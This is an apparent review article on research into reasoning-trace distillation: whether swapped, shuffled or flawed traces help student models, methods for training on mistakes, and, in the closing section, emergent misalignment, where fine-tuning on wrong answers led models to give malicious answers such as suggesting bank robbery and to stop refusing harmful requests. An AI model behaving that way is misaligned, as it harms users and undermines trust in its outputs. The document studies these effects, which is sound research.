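Swapped traces kept their large advantage on caves and random walls when the researchers repeated the training from a different random start (87.8% against 66.3% on caves). But some of that advantage may come from models finishing their traces more often. The checker couldn't parse 31% of the traces from the random-wall model trained on correct traces, compared with 4% from the one trained on swapped traces, and many of the models' traces reached the 32,000-token limit without producing a route. A model that has learned to write a trace for some other maze can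 write one of a familiar length, however long the real search would be. The 27-point difference in unparsed traces is larger than the 17-point difference in average accuracy, so it could explain the whole advantage if most of those traces never led to a usable route.

Training on a mix of correct and swapped traces gave lower accuracy than training on either alone. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 Wilson mazes, accuracy fell as the share of swapped traces rose, to 64.7% with a quarter swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters. With all the traces swapped, it was at least as high as with none. The researchers take this as a sign that traces need to be consistent rather than meaningful. Another possibility is that a model trained on a mix has to learn two skills, reading a route from a matching trace and finding a route without one, and has fewer examples of each.

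Further training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on 10,000 new mazes improved the models' routes but did not reliably improve their traces. The random-wall model trained on correct traces went from solving 56.2% of mazes of its own type to solving 89.1%, while the share of its correct routes with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Its counterpart trained on swapped traces went from solving 89.1% to 98.5% and still wrote no valid traces. For the Wilson model trained on correct traces, validity rose slightly, from 97.1% to 98.2%.

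### Should anyone read these tokens as thoughts?

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, argue more broadly that researchers should stop calling the tokens before an answer "reasoning" or "thinking", because there is little evidence that they describe how the model reached its answer. They accept that some traces may be meaningful to a reader, but say that a trace doesn't have to be meaningful to help the model. Users who want to know whether an answer is right should therefore check the answer itself, not judge how convincing the trace sounds.

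Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, asked 100 people to rate four types of trace, with 25 people per type. Long traces from DeepSeek-R1 scored lowest for helping people understand the answer, at 3.31 out of 5, while short traces built by fixed rules scored 4.86. Yet three of the four student models they trained did best with the DeepSeek-R1 traces. Ease of reading is therefore a poor guide to a trace's training value. But a trace that people find hard to read can still be correct, so this doesn't show that meaning is unimportant.

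The maze results may not extend to language models in general. The maze models were small and trained only on mazes. The prompt also described the whole maze, so a model could in principle find the route without using its trace. And a swapped trace is still a well-formed A* search, but for a different maze, so the model can learn from it how cells connect and how costs add up.

Valmeekam and colleagues addressed the first of these objections by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained language model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the A* traces written out in English. They describe the results as largely consistent with those of the small models, because training on swapped traces raised accuracy well above its level before fine-tuning on most types of maze. The results look different when compared with answers-only training.

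| Training data for Qwen3-8B-Base | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

Training on swapped traces led to lower scores than training on correct ones for all five types of maze, and lower scores than training without traces for four. On depth-first mazes, correct traces raised the score by 21 points, while swapped traces added nothing. For this student model, any benefit from the traces depended on their matching the maze.

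### When the problem needs its intermediate results

Puduppully and colleagues tried the same swap on their synthetic word problems, again with small models trained from scratch. On problems no longer than those in training, the model trained on swapped traces answered 82% correctly, compared with 100% for the model trained on correct traces. Its accuracy fell steeply with length, from nearly 100% on problems with up to four operations to 30% on those with eleven and 20% on those with fifteen. The model trained on correct traces still solved 98.8% of the fifteen-operation problems. On even longer problems, the swapped-trace model scored 16% to 17%, about what it would get by always answering zero.

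A likely reason is that a model can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence before it writes a token. It can solve a short problem internally and ignore the irrelevant trace. For a long problem, it needs to write down intermediate results, and a trace about another problem doesn't contain them. The steady decline with length fits this account, though the experiment didn't measure what happened inside the model.

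A wrong trace may do little harm if the task doesn't need intermediate results. Bhambri and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to answer questions about a given text. The correct traces named the type of question and quoted the relevant fact, while the incorrect ones named the wrong type and quoted the wrong fact. On questions about events that overlap in time, Qwen3-1.7B scored 63.9% after training on incorrect traces, 52.9% after training on correct ones and 60.3% after training on answers alone. But on MARCO, a set of real search queries, training on correct traces led to a higher score than training on incorrect ones (26.3% against 20.3%).

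Training on correct traces beat training on incorrect ones in four of seven comparisons, but it beat training on answers alone in only two. The paper treats the mixed results as evidence that correct traces aren't necessary for correct answers. The results also show that these traces seldom helped. The flaw may not have transferred fully, since on the questions about time, the two smaller students trained on wrong facts still quoted the right fact in 57% and 74% of cases.

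### Putting the trace after the answer

An earlier experiment measured separately what a student gains from training on traces and what it gains from writing them. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) had a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model write traces for multiple-choice questions. They placed each trace either before or after the answer in the training text. A student that learns to answer first gets no help from writing a trace, because it has already given its answer. The researchers also shuffled all the words in each trace. The table shows accuracy on CommonsenseQA, where guessing would give 20%.

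| Training text | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.1 | 67.8 | 68.5 |
| Trace, then answer | 67.2 | 70.8 | 70.6 |
| Answer, then trace | 70.9 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| Shuffled trace, then answer | 34.6 | 19.4 | 25.8 |
| Answer, then shuffled trace | 69.6 | 72.2 | 71.1 |

All three students did best when the trace came after the answer, so for these questions the benefit came from training on the trace, not from reasoning at test time. Word order hardly mattered when the trace was in that position. Fifteen words from each trace, chosen for their influence on the answer, worked about as well as the whole trace even without grammar, but fifteen words that were merely similar to the answer gave almost no benefit.

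Students did very badly when trained to write shuffled traces before the answer. They had to produce words in no predictable order and then base their answer on them. On QuaRel, a set of questions with two options, Gemma-2B scored 20.5%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model must often have failed to give a readable answer. Hiding words caused a similar problem. When the researchers replaced a large share of the words with a blank marker, students often wrote long runs of blank markers, sometimes until they reached the length limit.

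This result comes from small models answering commonsense questions and shouldn't be expected to hold for long arithmetic. In the published example, the trace also begins with the answer, so even the students that wrote the trace first may have chosen an answer before giving any reasons.

### Students that ignore their own traces

A student can write a sensible trace and still not use it. In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained 3-billion-parameter T5 models to write a trace and then answer commonsense questions. They then randomly replaced half the tokens in each student's own trace and had it answer from the damaged version. On CommonsenseQA, the accuracy of the student trained on human-written traces fell by only 1.1 percentage points, so it had evidently learned to answer from the question. Larger students were more accurate, but their traces were less informative about their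 answers.

The researchers attribute this partly to shortcuts in the questions and partly to poor traces. They read 100 traces from GPT-3 and found that 37% did not justify the answer. Such traces do little to teach a student to base its answer on the trace. To tie traces more closely to answers, the researchers had the teacher favour words that are more probable given the right answer than given a wrong one. They also trained the student on traces that support a wrong answer, with that wrong answer as the target. The same question then has different answers depending on the trace, so the shortcut no longer works. Accuracy stayed about the same, and the students' answers became more sensitive to changes in their traces.

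Meaningless traces can be harmless for two reasons. The student may never have relied on its traces, as in *SCOTT*, or it may have learned during training that they were irrelevant, as in the mazes. Neither case shows that the same flaws would be harmless in a student that does use its traces.

### When sensible traces make answers worse

Traces that do influence the answer can also mislead. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 18 datasets, with and without GPT-3.5 traces that ended in the right answer. Traces raised accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on all four mathematics datasets but lowered it on 11 of the 18. Accuracy fell mainly on simpler tasks, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing.

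To find the cause, the researchers took three datasets where traces had done harm and replaced the traces with meaningless filler of the same length. Accuracy returned to about the level of training on answers alone, so the harm came from the traces' content, not their length. The researchers also examined 100 questions that the student got wrong with traces and right without them. In 75 cases the trace was illogical or missed the point, and in 23 it only restated the question. In the other two, the student's reasoning was sound but its answer contradicted it.

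A student may follow its trace on some questions and ignore it on others, which could explain why this result seems to conflict with *SCOTT*, in which students largely ignored their traces. Zhu and colleagues chose cases where writing a trace had changed a right answer to a wrong one, so they were bound to find traces that affected the answer.

### Why swapping can be harmless when shuffling isn't

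Shuffling the steps of mathematics traces lowered the score of Li and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter student by about 10 points. Moving steps around within the right trace did more harm than using the wrong trace altogether, which seems odd, but the two changes leave different things intact, as the table shows.

| Change to the trace | Order within the trace | Link to the problem | Effect on accuracy |
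|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped, mazes, small models | Intact | Lost | None or a gain, compared with correct traces |
| Swapped, mazes, pretrained 8B model | Intact | Lost | Mostly slightly below answers alone |
| Swapped, word problems | Intact | Lost | Small loss on short problems, collapse on long ones |
| Wrong fact quoted, questions about a text | Intact | Partly kept | Mixed |
| All words shuffled, before the answer | Lost | Kept | Collapse |
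| All words shuffled, after the answer | Lost | Kept | Almost none |
| Steps shuffled, competition mathematics | Kept only within steps | Kept | Loss of 10 points |

A swapped trace is easy for the student to write because each line follows from the one before, but it never helps find the answer during training, so the student learns to ignore it. A shuffled trace still contains steps that lead to the answer, so the student learns to rely on it but can't write the steps in an order that works. This explanation fits the results in the table, though no single experiment has compared swapping and shuffling in the same pretrained student.

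The amount of shuffling also matters. When Puduppully and colleagues shuffled tokens in their training traces at a rate of 10%, accuracy on problems with 20 operations was 83.9%, against 83.3% with clean traces, although none of the student's traces passed the checker. At 30%, accuracy fell to 43.5%. Most of the intermediate results presumably remained usable at the lower rate. Position also seems to matter. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) found that replacing the beginning or end of a trace reduced a model's confidence in its answer, but replacing the middle steps did not. It also found that fine-tuning on only the beginnings and ends of traces matched or beat more complex methods.

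Some proposed explanations now have direct support. Training on a trace can help even when the student never uses it to reach an answer, as the results with traces placed after the answer show. The filler experiments are evidence against the idea that traces help only by giving the model more tokens in which to compute. When Wadhwa and colleagues put a fixed number of filler tokens before the answer, about 11 of them improved GPT-2's accuracy, but no number improved it as much as real traces did.

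The explanations for the maze results are still conjectures. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a trace works as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some extra text A for which

P(correct answer | T + A) > P(correct answer | T)

and nothing in this inequality requires A to be readable. They call the idea speculative, and it doesn't predict which texts will help. A simpler possibility is that swapped traces give an untrained model practice with grids, walls and neighbouring cells, which would explain why they did nothing for a pretrained model that had almost mastered Wilson mazes from answers alone. Training a small maze model on filler of the same length as the A* traces, or on swapped traces placed after the route, would help to separate these explanations. *Beyond Semantics* reports neither test.

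## Is it better to discard flawed traces or to train on them as mistakes?

Student models usually become more accurate when they are trained on flawed traces as mistakes than when those traces are discarded. In comparisons with about the same amount of training data, the gain was two to four percentage points, and not all of it came from the mistakes. Training on badly designed corrections can also produce worse results than training on ordinary correct traces. Much depends on whether the loss trains the student to write a wrong line, repair it or avoid it.

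### Four uses of a wrong sign

Suppose a teacher model wrongly expands 5 − 2(x − 3) = 1 to 5 − 2x − 6 = 1 and gets x = −1. A researcher who keeps this trace can use it in four ways.

| Use | What the student trains on | What the loss rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The wrong trace as it stands | Writing the minus sign |
| Correction | The wrong line, then "−2 times −3 is +6, so 5 − 2x + 6 = 1", then x = 5 | Repairing the line |
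| Contrast | The wrong trace paired with the correct one | Making the plus sign more probable relative to the minus sign |
| Lowering | The wrong trace with a negative coefficient | Making the minus sign less probable |

Imitation is the plain fine-tuning that cost Yu and colleagues' students so little accuracy.

The effect of training on corrections depends on where the wrong line appears. If it is part of the text that the student learns to write, the loss rewards the mistake just as imitation does, and only the later tokens teach the repair. If it is part of the prompt, the student learns the repair without being trained to make the mistake.

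Training a student to lower the probability of a flawed trace pushes harder against a mistake as the student stops making it. The push on each token is proportional to one minus the token's probability, a factor that is 0.9 when the mistaken minus sign has probability 0.1 and 0.99 when it has probability 0.01. In imitation, the same factor makes the push fade as the student learns, because the token's probability rises. The push to lower probability also falls on the sound algebra in the rest of the trace.

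### Recovering from a flawed opening

Amjith and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to recover from a wrong first step. They had GPT-4o-mini write first steps for competition problems from the MATH dataset, each with one subtle error in either calculation (such as a flipped sign or dropped term) or reasoning (such as a misapplied rule). One of these steps gives each angle of a regular n-sided polygon as 180n/(n − 2) degrees, which has the fraction upside down. For the problem's seven-sided figure, the formula gives 252 degrees instead of about 129, so a careful solver could notice the mistake.

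Qwen3-4B had to continue from the opening as if it had written that opening itself. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning with their final-answer reward. A continuation of 5 − 2x − 6 = 1 would earn that reward only if it ended at x = 5. They used 500 training problems and trained each version of the model for 150 steps with the same settings. The table shows accuracy on 100 problems without an inserted opening and 100 with a flawed one.

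| Training | No inserted opening (%) | Flawed opening (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 20 |
| Reinforcement learning, no flawed openings | 41 | 19 |
| Calculation errors | 37 | 21 |
| Reasoning errors | 38 | 23 |
| Both kinds of error | 41 | 24 |

Training on both kinds of error gave the best recovery without any loss on ordinary problems. The design is fair, since the runs differed only in their openings. But the 5-point advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning has a standard error of almost 6 points if the two results are independent. Amjith and colleagues acknowledge that the error bars overlap too much for a strong conclusion. They also suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning makes a model easier to mislead, but their evidence is a difference of one problem.

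They describe the improvement on ordinary problems as statistically significant, but even the largest gain, from 31% to 41%, has a standard error of about 7 points by the same calculation. The starting score is also suspiciously low. In the experiment by Chandra and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a smaller and older model, solved 53% of MATH500 problems without additional training. Qwen3-4B may often have run out of space or failed to mark its answer, in which case some of the gain came from learning to finish its answers properly.

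### Corrections as training text

In 2024, Ye and colleagues pretrained models on synthetic word problems whose solutions included false starts that were then retracted. These models became more accurate than models pretrained on the same amount of error-free data. Light fine-tuning did not teach error correction to a model that had seen only error-free solutions in pretraining. The researchers concluded that correcting errors is a different skill from reasoning without them.

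Later methods try to teach models to correct their mistakes after pretraining. Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing*, used questions from MMLU-Pro and traces from a teacher model, DeepSeek V4. When a trace reached the wrong option, they gave the teacher the correct option and asked it to continue as though it had noticed a problem mid-thought. In their example, the teacher calculates the perimeter of a 3-by-2 rectangle as 3 × 2 = 6, then says that this is the area and adds the four sides to get 10. The student learns to write the whole text, including the initial mistake.

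These corrections made little difference. Averaged over three students of 3 to 4 billion parameters, accuracy was 51.6% with the original traces and 52.5% with the corrected ones. When the students' reasoning limit at test time was halved, the figures were 52.8% and 52.7%. Each student was trained only once, and a score on a test of about 2,400 questions has a standard error of roughly a percentage point. The original traces included the wrong ones uncorrected, so this comparison shows how correcting them differs from imitating them, not from discarding them.

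A length limit may have weakened the corrections. Goncharov and colleagues kept only the first 8,192 characters of each trace, which truncated a fifth of the traces in the corrected set. The correction comes at the end, so any wrong trace that exceeded the limit lost some or all of it.

Their full method reached 57.2%, but most of that gain did not come from the mistakes. For every 1,024 traces, they added 256 examples that gave only the answer letter, and accuracy rose to 55.1% even when they chose the questions for these examples at random. The rest of the gain came from choosing questions on which the student was less certain than larger models.

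In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025) put wrong traces in the student's prompt and train it to write only correct ones. Their method, CoPeD, has two tasks, each making up half of the loss. In one, the student reads a question and writes a correct trace and the answer. In the other, it reads the question, a wrong trace and the sentence "the rationale is wrong", and writes the correct trace.

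The method also seems to improve the reasoning. Two OpenAI models judged whether each trace supported the correct answer. On average, they found that 59.3% of traces from an ordinarily distilled student did, compared with 70.2% from a student trained with the full version of CoPeD and 73.2% from the teacher. These figures don't measure how many of a trace's steps are true.

### Matching the correction to the student

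Those two methods use mistakes that come wholly or partly from a teacher, and the student may never make them. Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, collected the student's own mistakes by having it attempt each training problem five times. They then sorted the problems by the share of attempts that failed and the share of failures that gave the most common wrong answer.

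If four of five attempts at the sign problem fail and all four give x = −1, the student counts as "stubborn", and the teacher corrects that mistake from several angles. If the four failures give −1, −1, 3 and 7, the student counts as "inconsistent", and the teacher supplies a complete method. If only one or two attempts fail, the teacher keeps the correct part of the solution and fixes the rest.

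The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote five corrections for each problem. Zhu and colleagues discarded those with wrong answers and chose the one whose first eight sentences after the error were most probable under the student. They reasoned that the first steps in recovering from a mistake are the hardest for the student to write, and that later steps are easy. In 90% of the training examples, the failed attempt is in the prompt, and the student writes a short diagnosis followed by the corrected solution. The other 10% contain only the question and the corrected solution.

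The form of the correction made a large difference. When Zhu and colleagues used a single prompt for every failure, asking for the smallest possible repair, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 72.9% on five sets of math problems. It averaged 79.0% with the full method and 75.9% with plain correct traces for the failed problems. A student that keeps reaching the same wrong answer may need a different approach, but a small repair keeps most of the old one.

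### Contrasting two similar traces

A correct and an incorrect trace for the same problem can differ in almost every word, which makes it hard to tell what the student should learn from comparing them. In *Capture the Key in Reasoning to Enhance CoT Distillation Generalization*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore built pairs of correct and incorrect traces that are nearly identical. Their method, EDIT, starts with traces from a teacher model, ChatGPT, for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite 1,402 wrong traces after giving it the right answers. They also had it corrupt 3,805 correct traces after showing it examples of right and wrong ones.

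The student, LLaMA2-7B, first trained on all the correct traces. An edit-distance algorithm then found the tokens that differed between the correct and wrong trace in each pair, about 4.7% of the text. Further training raised the probability of these tokens in the correct trace and lowered it in the wrong one. For the two versions of the sign problem, the loss would cover only the sign and the numbers that change because of it.

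Lowering the probability of the wrong tokens had only a fortieth of the weight of raising that of the correct ones, yet both seemed necessary. Without this second stage, the student averaged 44.3% on five benchmarks. Raising the correct tokens alone gave 45.0%, lowering the wrong ones alone gave 44.3%, and doing both gave 46.5%. Doubling the weight on lowering the wrong tokens reduced the average to 44.4%. The chosen setting was the best of the five that Dai and colleagues report on these same benchmarks, so 46.5% may be slightly inflated.

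Pairs built from the teacher's real mistakes were more useful than pairs built from invented ones. The 1,402 pairs with real mistakes gave 46.4% on their own, about the same as all 5,207 pairs, while the 3,805 with invented mistakes gave 46.1%.

### Lowering the probability of a wrong trace

Setlur, Garg and colleagues argued for training on wrong solutions in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning by Eight-Fold* (2024). They found that training a model on more and more of its own correct solutions could reinforce irrelevant habits until extra data stopped helping. Adding wrong solutions helped as much as collecting eight times as many synthetic problems, provided that training rewarded or penalised individual steps. With the sign error, such a method would penalise the line where the minus sign appears but not the valid algebra after it.

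Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, use a simpler method that treats each trace as a whole. Their method, REDI, first fine-tunes a student on 78,000 correct traces. It then trains the student on 53,000 pairs, each with a correct trace c and a wrong trace w for the same problem, using the loss

loss = −log p(c) / |c| + α log p(w) / |w|

where |c| and |w| are the lengths of the traces in tokens. With α = 0, the loss is ordinary fine-tuning on the correct traces, averaged per token. With α = 1, both traces have equal weight. In the version published in 2026, Xu and colleagues liken this loss to REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning methods.

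At a high learning rate, α = 1 made the student improve quickly and then collapse, as the probabilities of correct and wrong traces fell together. The two kinds of trace share most of their vocabulary and many of their steps, so lowering the probability of one can also lower the probability of the other. Setting α to 0.8 prevented the collapse at the same learning rate, but values of 0.5 and 0.2 tended to lower the student's best accuracy.

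A common alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), has a brake built in. If p₀ is the student's probability before this stage, its loss is

loss = −log σ(β[log(p(c)/p₀(c)) − log(p(w)/p₀(w))])

where σ is the sigmoid function. As the quantity in square brackets grows, the push on the pair weakens. With β = 0.1, the push drops to a fifth of its initial strength when that quantity reaches about 22. With β = 0.001, this takes about 2,200, so the brake hardly works. Xu and colleagues found that small values of β gave the highest accuracy and the greatest risk of collapse.

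A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 41.9% on five benchmarks. Training it further raised the average to 47.2% with the best DPO run and 48.3% with REDI. But when Dai and colleagues used DPO on their own pairs, their student's average fell to 8.1%, and it wrote an answer without reasoning and then repeated itself endlessly. They attribute this to the similarity of the paired traces. Their settings may also have contributed, since they made ten passes through the data at a learning rate 50 times that of Xu and colleagues' best DPO run, which made one pass. The models and data also differ, so neither explanation is certain.

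Some of the traces labeled incorrect in REDI are probably correct. Xu and colleagues counted a trace as correct only if a judge model and a checking program both accepted it. If either wrongly rejected a correct answer, the trace would be labeled incorrect, and training would then make the model less likely to produce a sound trace.

### Grading the student's own mistakes

On-policy distillation uses mistakes differently, because a wrong token in the student's own trace marks a place where the student and teacher disagree. In *ReNIO*, Lin, Chen and Zhang (2026) compared students trained only on their wrong attempts with students trained only on their correct ones. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B as the student, those trained on wrong attempts scored an average of 2.6 points higher on three mathematics competitions. When the teacher was a frozen copy of the student, the advantage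 was 2.5 points.

Students trained only on correct attempts wrote shorter responses and used fewer words such as "wait" and "maybe". Lin and colleagues think correct attempts mainly reinforce what the student can already do and make it overconfident. But a student fails more often on harder problems, so the correct and incorrect attempts also differ in how hard their problems are, as in the programming experiment by Ahmad and colleagues. Using one correct and one incorrect attempt at each problem would remove that difference.

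ReNIO gives more weight to attempts that are probably wrong, and it doesn't need them to reach an answer. For each token, it divides the student's probability by the teacher's. If the student gives the minus sign probability 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.02, the ratio is 30. On later tokens the ratio soon returns towards 1, because the teacher tends to continue from the wrong line once it is in the context. ReNIO therefore ignores ratios below a threshold and weights the attempt by the geometric mean of the rest.

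The weighting raised Qwen3-1.7B's average from 40.4% to 42.0% with the larger teacher, and from 40.8% to 42.8% with the copy of itself. These are small gains on 90 problems, even with 12 attempts at each. The average fell below that of ordinary distillation without a cap on extreme ratios (40.1%) or without rescaling the weights in each batch (39.5%).

### How much of the gain comes from the mistakes?

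Methods that use flawed traces usually train the student on more text than answer filtering does, so a fair comparison gives the student trained on filtered traces as much training. In the table, the first column of scores gives the usual result with right-answer traces, the second gives the result with right-answer traces and about as much training as the method uses, and the third gives the method's result. The first three rows share one set of benchmarks, the last two share another, and the row for Xu and colleagues uses a third.

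| Source | Student | Right answers, usual amount (%) | Right answers, matched amount (%) | With mistakes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | LLaMA2-7B | 41.8 | 42.8 | 46.5 |
| Xie and colleagues | LLaMA2-7B | 44.3 | – | 51.8 |
| Xie and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 53.6 | – | 59.8 |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.9 | 45.8 | 48.3 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 75.9 | 79.0 |
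| Zhu and colleagues | DeepSeek-Math-7B | – | 78.1 | 80.0 |

The largest gains came from CoPeD's correction task, but unlike the others, they lack a matched comparison. The task uses each correct trace as a target a second time, so the student gets more practice on good reasoning as well as on correcting mistakes. Xie and colleagues also tried a version without any wrong traces, which gave more weight to traces and answers that the student found easy to predict. That alone raised LLaMA2-7B to 49.4% and Mistral-7B to 59.3%, which was most of the gain seen with correction.

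The first two rows also show how much ordinary training settings matter. Dai and colleagues used the same student, teacher and benchmarks as Xie and colleagues, but the two groups' results for standard distillation differ by 2.5 points, which is as large as some of the matched gains.

Repeating the correct traces until the amount of data matched EDIT's accounts for one point of EDIT's gain. Imitating all the traces, with the wrong ones labeled, gave 43.8%. Another part of the gain comes from the 1,402 rewritten traces, which cover problems that a filter would have removed. Fine-tuning on these and the original correct traces, with no mistakes in the loss, gave 44.3%. This leaves 2.2 points for the contrast between right and wrong. However, each pass of the contrast stage took more than twice as long as one of ordinary fine-tuning, so the comparison controls for the amount of data but not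 for computing time.

Xu and colleagues did not run a matched comparison, but their results allow a rough one. The REDI student in the table made three passes through 78,000 correct traces and one through 53,000 pairs of traces, or about 340,000 traces in total. Another student made five passes through only the correct traces, about 390,000, and averaged 45.8%. The REDI student scored 2.5 points higher with slightly less training, although Xu and colleagues tuned REDI more carefully. When they applied REDI to the student with five passes, its average rose to 49.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning had stopped helping on MATH-500 by then, so more of it would probably not have produced this gain.

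The best control comes from Zhu and colleagues, who trained a second group of students on one plain correct trace per problem, with the same teacher, problems and training settings. Their method beat this control by 3.1 and 1.9 points. However, it used a score to choose each correction from up to five candidates, whereas the control used the first correct trace. When they chose the corrections at random, the advantage was only 0.7 and 0.9 points. Most of the gain may therefore come from choosing text that suits the student, which could also work for plain traces. To test this, they would have to choose the plain traces by the same score.

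### Do corrections help with new kinds of error?

A student model that has learned to repair flipped signs might have learned to check its work in general, or only to look for flipped signs. We can't tell which from its accuracy on new problems. Zhu and colleagues' student models improved on three sets of word problems that weren't used to build the training data, but the kinds of error may have been the same as in training.

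Dai and colleagues came closer to testing this by training students on 412 pairs with a single kind of mistake. Students averaged 44.9% when trained on logical errors, 44.6% on gaps in knowledge and 44.5% on miscalculations, compared with 44.3% without the contrast stage. The researchers conclude that students learn the most general lesson from logical errors, but differences of a few tenths of a point are too small to show that. The tests also measured how many answers were correct, not whether mistakes had been fixed.

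Student models with correction training are poor at detecting their own errors. Xie and colleagues had their student classify each of its traces as right or wrong and rewrite the ones it classified as wrong. Its accuracy was about the same as without checking, and they suspect that small models generalise poorly to other types of reasoning error. When the researchers marked the traces that had led to wrong answers, the student corrected 15% to 30% of those answers. Even that may not reflect much skill, because most of the questions were multiple choice, and with four options, a random choice among the remaining three would be right a third of the time.

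These results fit Ye and colleagues' finding that light fine-tuning does not teach a model to correct itself. Amjith, Dai, Xie and Goncharov all used LoRA instead of training the whole model. Their student models may have benefited from extra practice in reasoning without learning to check their work in general.

Amjith and colleagues could have tested this, since they trained separate models on calculation errors and reasoning errors. But their flawed test openings mix both kinds, and they report only the total score. Separate scores would show whether a model trained on sign flips and dropped terms can recover from a misapplied rule, although with only 100 test problems, the difference would have to be very large to stand out from chance.

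## Can flawed traces change how a model behaves outside the task?

Training on wrong solutions can make a model behave badly on questions unrelated to the task. In the most direct experiment, a 27-billion-parameter model trained on badly wrong solutions to grade-school word problems gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions more than 60% of the time. But these mistakes were deliberate, and mild ones had little effect, so a teacher's ordinary errors may be much less risky. A student can also pick up bad behaviour from error-free traces if the teacher behaves badly.

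### From wrong advice to malicious answers

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) excludes changes that are only a loss of ability. By that definition, a student model that starts recommending fraud after training on wrong algebra is misaligned, but one that only gets worse at science is not.

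In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested whether incorrect answers were enough to cause the effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including mathematics and science, with a correct, a subtly wrong and an obviously wrong response to each. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set and gave each resulting model 44 prompts designed to reveal misalignment. A response counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

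Training on each set of wrong answers caused significant misalignment, to a similar degree, while training on the correct sets did not. One model trained on wrong car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. The scoring may explain this, because models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more absurd or satirical responses, which the grader counted as incoherent instead of misaligned.

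### Five grades of wrong arithmetic

Chen and colleagues found in *Persona Vectors* (2025) that training a model on invalid solutions to mathematics problems made it more inclined to "evil" behaviour. They used two levels of mistake, which Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues extended to five in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026).

The researchers told a model to solve GSM8K problems with one natural-looking mistake and to carry the wrong value through to the answer (a propagated error). The model then rewrote each solution three times, making it more wrong each time. GPT-4.1-mini rated all the versions for wrongness, and the researchers sorted them into five sets with at least 1,672 different questions each. Before training, they removed the instructions to make mistakes.

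In one problem, the maximum reward in a game is half of 240 and a player gets 90% of it, so the correct answer is 108. The table shows three of the wrong solutions.

| Grade | What the solution does | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mildest | Sets up 120 × 0.90 correctly, then states the wrong result | 110 |
| Middle | Takes the maximum as 360, then correctly finds 90% of it | 324 |
| Most severe | Takes the maximum as 480 and the share as 10%, then multiplies by 0.5 | 240 |

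Qwen3.6-27B gave misaligned answers 4% of the time after training on the set with the mildest errors and over 60% after training on the set with the most severe. Its general abilities barely changed, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the problem. The pattern was the same with trivia, cooking and sports questions, and in tests on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-4-31B. Qwen2.5-7B also stopped refusing harmful requests, even after training on the mildest errors.

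The 4% figure may have little to do with errors. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that 4.5% and 5.9% of coherent responses were misaligned for models trained on two sets of harmless preferences. The models and graders differ, but these results suggest that fine-tuning on any kind of unusual data can produce a misalignment rate of a few percent.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also measured the models' traits with persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. The more wrong the training answers were, the further the models' activity on neutral questions shifted towards dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism.

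### Why would wrong sums make a model malicious?

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including some who give bad advice. Training on wrong answers would strengthen these characters, because imitating them makes such answers more likely, and would bring out their other habits as well. The researchers found an internal "toxic persona" feature that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play also became more active in other misaligned models.

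Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the harm comes from training a model to state what it still represents as false. After fine-tuning, their model wrote wrong solutions but still gave the true answer the higher probability in multiple-choice questions. In each subject, misalignment was higher when the original model more strongly represented the training answers as false, with a correlation above 0.8 on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another. If each correlation rests on only the five sets, a correlation of 0.8 could arise by chance about one time in ten, but the agreement across four subjects makes chance unlikely.

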